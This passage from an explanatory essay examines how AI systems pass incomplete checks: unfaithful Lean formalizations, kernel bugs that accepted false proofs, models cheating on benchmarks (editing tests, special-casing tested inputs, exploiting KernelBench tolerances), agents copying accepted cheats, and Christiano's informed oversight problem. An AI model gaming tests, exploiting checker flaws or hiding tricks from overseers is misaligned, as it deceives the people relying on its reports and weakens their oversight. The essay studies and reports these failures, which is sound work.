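| Did not compile | 29 |
| Compiled, and both models accepted it | 131 |
| Compiled, the models rejected it, and most reviewers agreed | 54 |
| Compiled, the models rejected it, but most reviewers found it faithful | 13 |

An expert also checked 70 of the 131 accepted translations and found 67 faithful. If the rest were similar, about 6 of the 131 were unfaithful. Adding these to the 54 gives about 60 unfaithful translations among the 198 that compiled, or 30%. Aristotle did better on a random sample of 60 statements from the same set. Of its 53 translations that compiled, most reviewers judged 47 faithful.

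Lean's error messages produced most of the agent's gain in translations that compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from unfaithful translations. An agent that keeps editing until the errors stop can get there by dropping an assumption or weakening the conclusion. This is the effect of selecting on an incomplete check, which here tests only whether the statement compiles.

Newer models make far fewer of these errors. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the same statements, GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of its own single attempts. A further review of the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected found only 4 real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 did part of that review, so it was judging some of its own translations, though the researchers had already compared the review method with human verdicts. The textbook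 statements are also fairly standard, and a research conjecture may need more care because it may require definitions that nobody has written in Lean before.

### Reading a statement is easier than reading a proof

Even with these errors, a human overseer has much less to do than before. Fermat's Last Theorem states that for positive whole numbers a, b and c, and any whole number n greater than 2, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. A student can check in a minute that a formal version matches this statement. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, and the referees found a gap that took until September 1994 to repair. The published proof runs to more than a hundred pages, and one bad step could have invalidated it.

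Suppose an author makes an error in one line out of every thousand. A 20-line statement then has a 98% chance of being free of errors, and a reader can go over each line several times. A 10,000-line proof contains about ten errors, and the reader has to find them all. With a proof assistant, the kernel checks the proof, so the reader only has to check the statement.

Those 20 lines can still be hard to read, because they depend on definitions elsewhere. In Lean's main mathematical library, dividing by zero gives zero, and subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects true statements that result from conventions like these. One is that the third coordinate of a certain rational number is a bijection, a perfect pairing between two sets. Lean stores a fraction together with a proof that its denominator isn't zero, and that proof is a function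 between two empty types, which counts as a perfect pairing. A mathematician who doesn't know how Lean encodes things could misread a correct statement. Library definitions do have the advantage that many people use them. If the definition of a continuous function were wrong, the hundreds of theorems that use it would soon stop making sense.

A reader can also test a statement by trying to prove what should follow from it. The true extreme value theorem immediately implies that the function has an upper limit on the interval, while the swapped version does not. Another warning sign is a proof that never uses one of the statement's assumptions, as when the proof of the swapped version never uses continuity. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a program that automates the first test. It generates statements that should follow from the original or imply it, then uses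 Lean to check whether they relate to the translation in the same way. On a set of examples with known errors, the program caught 89.6% of the unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3% of the unfaithful translations.

Their definition of faithfulness is flawed, however, because it counts two statements as the same if each can be proved from the other. Any two proved theorems meet this condition, since one can ignore the first and prove the second from scratch. The extreme value theorem and its trivial version would therefore count as the same statement. For some comparisons, Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test that also requires each proof to use the statement it starts from.

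People can also correct formal statements in public. Google DeepMind asks readers of *Formal Conjectures*, its collection of open problems written in Lean, to report and fix incorrect statements. Each fix takes a few lines and benefits everyone who works on the problem.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The kernel is itself a program, and in July 2026 it accepted a false proof. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. The project contained no "sorry", and a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently of Lean's kernel, accepted it too.

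Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the bug in a postmortem, much of which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users can define a new type by listing the ways to build its members, and the definition can use other types, which may take parameters. To process such a definition, the kernel replaced the inner type with a simplified stand-in and checked the stand-in instead. If the inner type never used one of its parameters, the parameter disappeared from the stand-in, so the kernel never checked it. The Collatz project hid a malformed expression there and derived a contradiction from it. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could just as well have "proved" the conjecture.

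On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the project to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. The release notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), dated the same day, confirm the bug and add that exploiting it also got past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors. The project is not evidence for or against the Collatz conjecture.

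Nanoda had accepted the project because of a different bug. It checked the parameter that the kernel skipped, but an older version failed to verify one detail of expressions that pick a component out of a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and Bailey's checker already had a fix about a week before Gopinathan's report. The malformed expression was one that the old version let through, whether by chance or by design. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

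Lean's developers have since turned the project into a public test for proof checkers. In Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of the 19 programs listed reject the false proof, including the current versions of the kernel and nanoda. The two that accept it are an old version of the kernel and a program that reads proofs without checking them.

This was one of several such bugs in 2026. Six days earlier, Lean (2026) had released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* records another, from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, whose false proof used only a standard axiom, so the list of axioms would not have revealed the problem. In September the security company Trail of Bits published a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that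 fits the margin* (2026) explains that the trick relied on a bug in a function that cuts up text, rather than in the kernel. An overseer who asked for the list of axioms would have seen one that didn't belong. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

How much these bugs matter depends on who writes the proofs. Only a program that sent its definition straight to the kernel could reach the Collatz bug, because Lean's ordinary front end catches the malformed expression. A mathematician who makes an honest mistake is therefore very unlikely to trigger it. But an AI system that is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts a proof could use a kernel flaw to earn the reward for any statement, true or false. Stroebl and colleagues' standard example of a check with no false passes is therefore only as reliable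 as the latest version of the checker, and stronger models will find its remaining bugs.

A better check does help here. A formal proof doesn't change after publication, so anyone can run it again through a corrected kernel, and a false one will then fail. A second checker also helps if it has little in common with the first. lean4lean, another checker, had the Collatz bug because that part of its design came from the kernel. To get past both Lean and nanoda, a false proof needed a separate bug in each.

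### Truth and understanding

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) reproduces in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but say that AI companies' push to solve them as a benchmark is harmful to mathematics. Their central point is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. They warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, points out that Terence Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had recently appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI.

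The medallists are in effect saying that "a valid proof of this statement" is an incomplete specification of what mathematicians want, because a kernel can accept a proof that nobody learns anything from.

The most persuasive reply comes from Gowers (2026), another Fields medallist, who denies in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that mathematics has one primary goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, others the reverse, and many fall somewhere in between. Gowers thinks this variety has been good for the subject and doesn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. A proof that the kernel accepts may give mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems most of what they want.

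This reply doesn't answer everything in the declaration, and Gowers doesn't claim it does. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from working on problems they never solve. At about age 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes, which are 1, 7, 19 and 37. The differences between those are 6, 12 and 18, which always increase by 6. The attempt didn't prove the theorem, but it made a later course on polynomials much easier to understand.

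People can still come to understand a proof after it has been accepted. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, as it sometimes does with human work. Yuen's experience fits this expectation. The OpenAI proof continues from where Yuen's own paper stopped, using techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know, though Yuen found the accompanying account of the model's reasoning opaque.

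The medallists' worry about fertile ground is harder to address this way, because it concerns how publishing many such proofs affects mathematicians. A proof is an artifact, but releasing it is an open-world action that can take away a student's reason to spend three years on a problem. No formal statement covers that effect. András Juhász of the University of Oxford replies in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, and shouldn't keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

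According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation of it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. Lean can't settle who deserves credit for the ideas in a proof, which was also in dispute over Navier–Stokes. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, argues that human understanding can deepen even as producing mathematics depends less on it, but considers it plausible that understanding will stall if universities don't adapt.

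## Code that passes its tests

Few programs come with a formal statement of what they should do, and fewer still with a proof that they do it. Most have a test suite, a collection of inputs paired with the outputs that the program should return. A test suite is a partial specification because it defines what the program must do only on the inputs it contains. It usually doesn't check whether another programmer could read the code. AI companies still use tests to train and compare coding models, because running them takes little compute and no human judgement.

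AlphaDev's 13 tests covered every list of three items because only the order of the items mattered. The inputs to a program that handles bookings or payments can't be reduced to a few cases in this way, so its tests can only check a sample of its behavior.

### What 300 passed tests show

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs that users give it, and a tester picks n of those inputs at random. The program passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and n is 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and it is lower for any higher p. So after 300 random tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

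The same reasoning works for any number of tests. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million with 95% confidence therefore takes about three million tests without a failure.

The rule is almost no use for detecting a fault that only one input triggers. A program that takes a 64-bit number has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. If it fails on one of them, 300 random tests have a chance of about 1.6 × 10^−17 of including that one. Trying every input at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The rule still holds, because the failure rate is far below 1%. But if the fault is a secret number that unlocks every account, anyone who knows the number can enter it at any time.

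The rule also assumes that the tests played no part in choosing the program. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 different programs, each of which fails on its own random 2% of inputs. Each program has only a 0.23% chance of passing 300 tests, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of them passes. An overseer who sees only that program would wrongly conclude that it fails less than 1% of the time. In the extreme case, a program that stores the 300 expected answers and returns zero for everything else is certain to pass, even though it is useless. Running 300 new random tests on the finished program restores the bound, as long as nobody uses those tests to choose between programs.

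Programmers usually pick test cases they expect to cause trouble, such as an empty text or a negative number, rather than choosing them at random. This finds more faults per test, but it gives no bound on the failure rate.

### Changes that pass but aren't ready to use

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review. Its *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the developers' tests, and its changes passed those tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work.

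| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% | More tests |
| No adequate tests for major parts | 91% | 100% | Partly a tool that lists lines no test runs |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% | A tool if it is missing, a reader if it is poor |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% | Automatic tools |
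| Verbose, brittle or hard to maintain | 64% | 50% | Mostly a reader |

Apart from faults in the main function, passing changes had about as many problems as failing ones, though four changes are too few to conclude much. METR estimated that a human would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing change, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the tasks.

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting a character such as a family emoji, which a computer stores as several codes. The agent's code counts the characters by adding one to the number of breaks between them, then checks whether the count is zero, which can't happen. A reader can see that the check is useless, but no test can detect this, because deleting the check would not change any output.

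METR (2026) ran a larger comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. AI companies regularly report scores on this benchmark, which uses automatic tests to grade each proposed change. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the problems. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written them.

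Maintainers are inconsistent judges, so METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. The acceptance rate was on average 35 percentage points below the grader's pass rate before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

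The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and more tests could catch many of those. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which usually only a reader would notice. The mix of reasons differed between models. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had many more changes that passed the tests and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

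The study is better evidence about the tests than about what AI agents can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes when the grader judged its work, but that length fell to about 8 minutes when the maintainers judged it. METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions could probably fix many of the quality problems. The models are also old by now.

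Tests can also be too strict. As OpenAI explains, developers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. In a small check of changes that the grader had rejected, METR found overly strict tests for only 1 of 27 problems.

### Sakana AI's faster GPU programs

Most of the faults that METR's reviewers listed were ordinary. A system that searches hard for a high score can also find a way around the test.

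In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The company said these programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the same operations in PyTorch, a standard library (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Sakana later admitted that the system had exploited loopholes in the evaluation, apologised and promised to revise the results.

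The evaluation used KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark that compares a program's output with PyTorch's and measures how long the program takes. (A "kernel" here is a GPU program, unrelated to Lean's kernel.) Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common ways models have gamed it. Some programs call the existing library instead of doing the work. Others do nothing, and pass because the evaluation reads its own answer from memory that the program has reused.

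Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the benchmark's weaknesses in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, a paper from Sakana. In some tasks the correct outputs were so small that errors fell within the margin the evaluation allowed. If the evaluation accepts any answer within 0.00001 of the correct one, and every correct answer is smaller than that, a program that always returns zero passes and takes almost no time to run. In other tasks the output hardly varied from one random input to the next, and each task had only one input configuration.

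The researchers ran a newer version of their system on 200 of the tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49, so the system did produce faster programs, but much of the reported gain was false. Some cheating programs had appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast as PyTorch, and a few such results are enough to distort an average. For example, if 98 programs run 1.5 times as fast and two others appear to run 80 times as fast, the average is 3.07.

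A program that skips the work runs faster than one that does it, so choosing the fastest passing program favours those that skip it. Researchers who use Sakana's published archive of about 30,000 programs now have to account for this. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest program marked correct, reviewed it for gaming, and moved on to the next fastest if it failed.

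A better automatic check would have exposed some of these programs. A GPU can read only so much memory per second. If the limit is 3 terabytes per second, reading 3 gigabytes takes at least a millisecond, so a program that finishes sooner can't have read all its input from memory. The Stanford lab's guidance for its revised benchmark includes checking whether a claimed speed makes sense. Lange and colleagues also built a stricter benchmark, which varies the inputs and measures running time in several ways.

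### Tests that only a cheat can pass

On an ordinary benchmark, a model can pass by doing the task honestly or by cheating, and someone has to read the code to find out which. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that doubles a number while a test expects it to turn 2 into 5. In another version, the tests expect both 4 and 5 for the same input. The researchers told the models to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain the problem if a test conflicted with the instructions, so every pass was a violation.

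They altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve large, multi-file projects, and 103 short but hard programming problems from another benchmark. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the large-project tasks when one test was wrong and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On the short problems with one wrong test, it cheated on only 2.9%. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised a test and returned the expected output. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

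These rates measure how often a model cheats when an honest solution can't pass. This happens in real projects whenever a test is wrong or, as OpenAI describes, too strict. The rates don't mean that 76% of GPT-5's passes on ordinary tasks were cheats, because an honest solution can pass an ordinary test.

Some of the cheating may have been confusion about what the user wanted. The researchers' loosest instructions were to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that chose the tests was obeying half of its instructions. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. But on large projects, similar wording lowered it only from 66% to 54%, and confusion is a less convincing explanation for the cheating that remained.

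### What hidden tests and reviewers change

The obvious reply to all these cases is to improve the check, and several improvements have large measured effects. Zhong and colleagues tried the following on tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change to the set-up | Models and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, large projects | 66% | 54% |
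| An option to stop and call a human | GPT-5, large projects | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and call a human | o3, large projects | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | Average of all models, large projects | 38% | 33% |

Giving models the option to stop barely lowered their scores on the original tasks, but it reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for some other models. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on large projects to almost nothing. It also lowered scores on the original tasks, since reading the tests helps a model work out what the user wants. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored those scores, though models could still cheat by writing code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

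Hiding the tests from an agent prevents it from fitting its code to them, but doesn't add the requirements they leave out. In METR's 2025 study, the agent never saw the tests, and the changes that passed still needed work.

A reviewer, which can be another model, can look for both problems. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 review records of agents at work. Both models caught 86–89% of the cheats on short problems, but on large projects Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. The agents gave plausible excuses for some cheats. One task was to replace outdated names for database settings, but the altered test required the program to prefer an outdated name. The agent did what the test required and called it backward compatibility, and the reviewer accepted this.

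How much such a reviewer helps depends on how many defective programs pass the tests. In the earlier example, 20 sound and 60 defective candidates passed. If a reviewer caught 60% of the defective ones and never rejected a sound one, 24 defective candidates would remain, more than half of the 44 left. If the reviewer caught 88%, about 7 would remain, roughly a quarter of those left.

Reviewers can find cheats that tests miss. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that up to 30% of a model's attempts on GSO, a benchmark for making real software run faster, were hacks that passed the correctness tests. GSO's developers now combine the tests with an automatic detector that follows written criteria. Lange and colleagues used model reviewers to screen GPU programs before slower tests on real hardware. The reviewers were right about 73% to 82% of the time on sets where guessing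 would score 50%. They were too unreliable for final approval, but the screening raised the share of programs that passed the hardware tests by up to 30%.

Rejecting a cheat doesn't necessarily stop other agents from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents, which could see their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated, about the same share as with no example. An overseer who rejects a cheat should therefore also remove it from the shared record.

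Since humans and models both miss cheats, some researchers plant loopholes in the tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a well-known set of coding tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a more reliable count than a reviewer's opinion, but an agent might still find a loophole that nobody planted.

### Current cheating rates

Agents also cheat when an honest solution exists. *EvilGenie* (2025) recorded explicit reward hacking by two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

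The most recent public comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports from it:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
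|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The ranking among the best models is uncertain. For example, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, so frequent cheating isn't unavoidable as models become more capable. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, which makes them a kind of hidden test. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

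These figures aren't comparable with GPT-5's 76%, so they don't show that OpenAI has almost solved the problem. ImpossibleBench's tests can't be passed honestly, while Gray Swan's agents work on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan also uses a definition of cheating that goes beyond gaming tests and includes damage done while completing a task. A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee good code either, since the agent that wrote the emoji function hadn't cheated.

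Even a low rate of cheating adds up when agents do a lot of work. If a company gave agents 10,000 tasks a day and they cheated as often as in Gray Swan's scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 80 times a day and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 6,280 times.

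## An essay that may be plagiarised

A teacher can read an essay closely and still miss plagiarism, because plagiarism depends on where the text came from. When a program's tests miss a fault, the fault is still in the code, so a reviewer who reads closely enough can find it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, named this difficulty the informed oversight problem in 2016. If an overseer wants original work but can judge only quality, an AI agent earns as much reward for copying a good, obscure essay as for writing an equally good one. Copying usually takes less effort, so training favours it. This happens even if the overseer judges quality perfectly, because the overseer doesn't know where the essay came from or how the agent produced it.

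Taylor and colleagues (2016) list informed oversight among eight research topics. They ask how to train a system to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately. Intelligence alone is not enough to judge the work accurately, because an examiner can write far better than the student and still not have read the book the student copied.

If the agent looked up its source while writing, a log of the files it opened will show this. But if training stored the source in the agent's parameters, there is no such log, and Christiano expected overseers to need new techniques to detect its use.

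### A library with 2^160 shelves

A simple model shows how large the overseer's disadvantage can be. It uses an oracle, a black box that answers queries but that nobody can look inside. A topic x is a string of 20 bits, and an essay y is a string of 400 bits. The oracle answers two kinds of query:

- Q(y) returns a 20-bit code for the essay y. The codes look random, and y counts as a good essay on topic x if Q(y) = x.
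- L(x, s) returns the essay on shelf s of a library's section on topic x. Every essay in that section is good.

The overseer wants a good essay on x that isn't from the library. An honest agent tries random strings until one has the right code. Each string has a 1 in 2^20 chance of having it, so this takes about a million queries on average. A plagiarising agent makes up a shelf number and asks for the essay there, which takes one query.

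The overseer's ordinary check is to ask for Q(y) and compare it with x. Both essays rightly pass, because both are good essays on x. Making this check more careful wouldn't help, since it already tests quality completely.

The overseer could instead try to find the essay in the library. If shelf numbers have 160 bits, each topic has 2^160 shelves, or about 1.5 × 10^48. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 5 × 10^31 years. A completed search would give a reliable answer, because an honest essay has only about a 1 in 2^220 chance of happening to be in the library.

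| Task | Queries |
|---|---|
| Write an honest essay | About 1,000,000 |
| Copy an essay | 1 |
| Check an essay's quality | 1 |
| Search every shelf for an essay | 2^160 |
| Confirm a copy when the shelf number is known | 1 |

With a million times as much computing power, the overseer would still need about 5 × 10^25 years, and making the library's shelf numbers 20 bits longer would cancel that gain without making copying any harder. But if the overseer knew the shelf number, it could expose the copy with one query. The agent had that number when it copied the essay, so the overseer lacks only 20 bytes of information about how the agent worked.

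Real libraries are much smaller, and an index can find a sentence's source almost instantly. Plagiarism software uses such an index to catch word-for-word copying from the texts it covers. Paraphrased, translated and unpublished sources are closer to the model, because the overseer has to guess both the source and how the agent changed it.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a similar example, in which an agent is supposed to output a random string but could instead output the oracle's answer to a query that begins with 111. The overseer couldn't tell the difference. One attempted solution rewards the agent for choosing its output in a provably random way. In the library model, the overseer could pick a random starting string and require the agent to try strings in numerical order from there. An honest essay would then be within a few million places of the start, and a library essay almost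 never would be. But nobody writes real essays by trying strings in order, and Arbital notes that the solution doesn't seem to generalise well.

William Saunders suggests relying on a small chance of detection in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. A penalty inversely proportional to the probability of catching forbidden actions makes them not worth taking. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. Suppose an agent gains 1 point by copying from one of a million books, and the overseer compares each essay with one of those books picked at random. If the penalty for being caught is 2 million points, copying earns the agent −1 point on average.

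This would deter an agent that knew about the penalty and could reason about it. An agent that learned only from experience would copy about a million essays, on average, before the overseer first caught it. In the library model, where the overseer guesses shelf numbers, the penalty would have to be more than 10^48 times the gain.

### Rejecting what the overseer doesn't understand

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, discussed the problem with Christiano online some years later. Dai had never understood why it mattered whether an AI system could make original art, and found Christiano's newer example, an agent that defends a computer system from attackers, more motivating. But Dai still didn't see the difficulty, and asked why an overseer that doesn't understand the rationale for an action can't give the action a low rating.

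Dai accepted that this would limit the agent to what the overseer could understand. But in Christiano's plan, iterated amplification, each overseer would be a human assisted by earlier AI systems. The overseer would become more capable at each step, which would raise the limit.

Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Aspirin, for example, went on sale in 1899, but nobody knew how it worked until 1971, so an overseer who insisted on understanding it would have refused it for 72 years. Making the overseer more capable doesn't solve this, because by the time it understands one such action, more capable agents will be finding others it doesn't.

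Refusing these actions makes the agent less competitive with systems trained on results. If a model trained on past data could predict that an action will turn out well but the overseer can't, the overseer's agent has no incentive to act on that prediction. A rival company that rewards results will get the benefits and risks of such actions.

A cautious overseer can discourage good original essays as well as copies. Suppose a plain original essay is worth 6 to the overseer, a polished original 10 and a polished copy −20. The overseer can see that an essay is polished but not where it came from. If it believes that 10% of polished essays are copies, it gives each one a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. That is more than the 6 for a plain essay, so the agent learns to hand in polished copies. If the overseer believes that 20% are copies, the reward falls to 4, and the agent learns to write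 plain essays. The agent then stops copying, but the overseer gets essays worth 6 from an agent that could have written polished originals worth 10.

Christiano also thought it was unclear what it would mean to accept only actions the overseer understands, because any action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't.

Dai suggested that the overseer could approve an action after seeing that it works. Christiano replied that this returns to the original problem, because the agent may know why an action that looked good wasn't. Dai then proposed that the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if the idea had been its own. The overseer would sometimes be wrong, but people who make their own decisions also fail to foresee some consequences. Christiano thought that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work.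 The exceptions are decisions found by luck or by a very powerful search, and he thought such searches were dangerous for the same reason the agent is.

Christiano then conceded that an overseer sometimes expects an action to turn out well only because similar actions have done so before. He said this reasoning is too useful to give up, but it brings back the same risk, even if the overseer approves every action in advance and never rewards results. Dai objected that people also run this risk when they decide for themselves. For example, an editor who keeps commissioning whichever writer gets the best reviews may be rewarding a plagiarist. Dai added that people who rely on what has worked before don't always understand why their decisions work, although Christiano had said they do.

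Dai's objection seems right, and it means that approval by foresight shares the problem with approval on results, though there is a large difference in degree. An editor might try a few dozen writers in a career, whereas training can try millions of essays and reinforce whatever scores well, so it is much more likely to find a way to fool the overseer.

### Rewarding explanations

Dai had also suggested that the agent explain each action, so that the overseer could use the explanation as a hint. Christiano objected that the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, which the agent has no incentive to give. He added that agents can also know things because of complicated regularities in their training data, which a hint can't convey. Another participant described an agent that searches for harmful plans that look good and come with a normal explanation. Asking such an agent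 for explanations would provide no protection.

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders tries to remove the incentive to hide a trick. In an earlier version of the idea, the agent earned a rating for its action plus a reward for an informative explanation. Suppose the explanation earns 5 points. The agent then gets −20 + 5 = −15 for admitting that a polished essay is a copy and 7 for keeping quiet, so it keeps quiet.

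Under Saunders's rule, the overseer rates the essay using all earlier explanations but not the one that came with it, and rewards an explanation only if the overseer learns something new from it. The first time the agent uses a trick and explains it, the agent gets 7 + 5 = 12. If the agent tries the trick again, the overseer recognises it, gives the essay −20 and doesn't reward the explanation. Because each essay is a separate training episode, the agent gains nothing by saving the trick for later.

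This works only if explanations generalise. Learning that the agent copied page 40 of a certain book helps the overseer catch one copy, but learning that it translates forgotten essays from Portuguese helps the overseer catch many. Saunders lists three further weaknesses. Training is harder because the agent is rewarded only once for each kind of explanation. The agent may learn to use a trick well before it learns to explain it, and the overseer can't detect the copying in the meantime. The proposal also doesn't help with tricks that nobody can explain in a general way.

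### Knowing what the agent knows

Christiano's proposed standard is that the overseer should know everything the agent knows about how good an action is. If the overseer meets this standard, a short argument suggests that its rewards will lead to good choices:

1. Let U(a) be the true value of an action a. The overseer sets the reward to E[U(a)], the value it expects given everything it believes.
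2. Assume that the agent always chooses the action with the highest reward, and that it chooses a₁ over a₂.
3. The overseer therefore expects a₁ to be more valuable than a₂.
4. The people in charge trust the overseer's beliefs more than the agent's or their own, so they should also expect a₁ to be more valuable.

For the essays, this removes the need for caution. If the agent knows that a polished essay is a copy, the overseer knows it too and gives it −20. A polished original gets the full 10, so the agent does best by writing one. The argument applies only to choices that the overseer rewards, so it doesn't guarantee what the agent will do in new situations after training ends.

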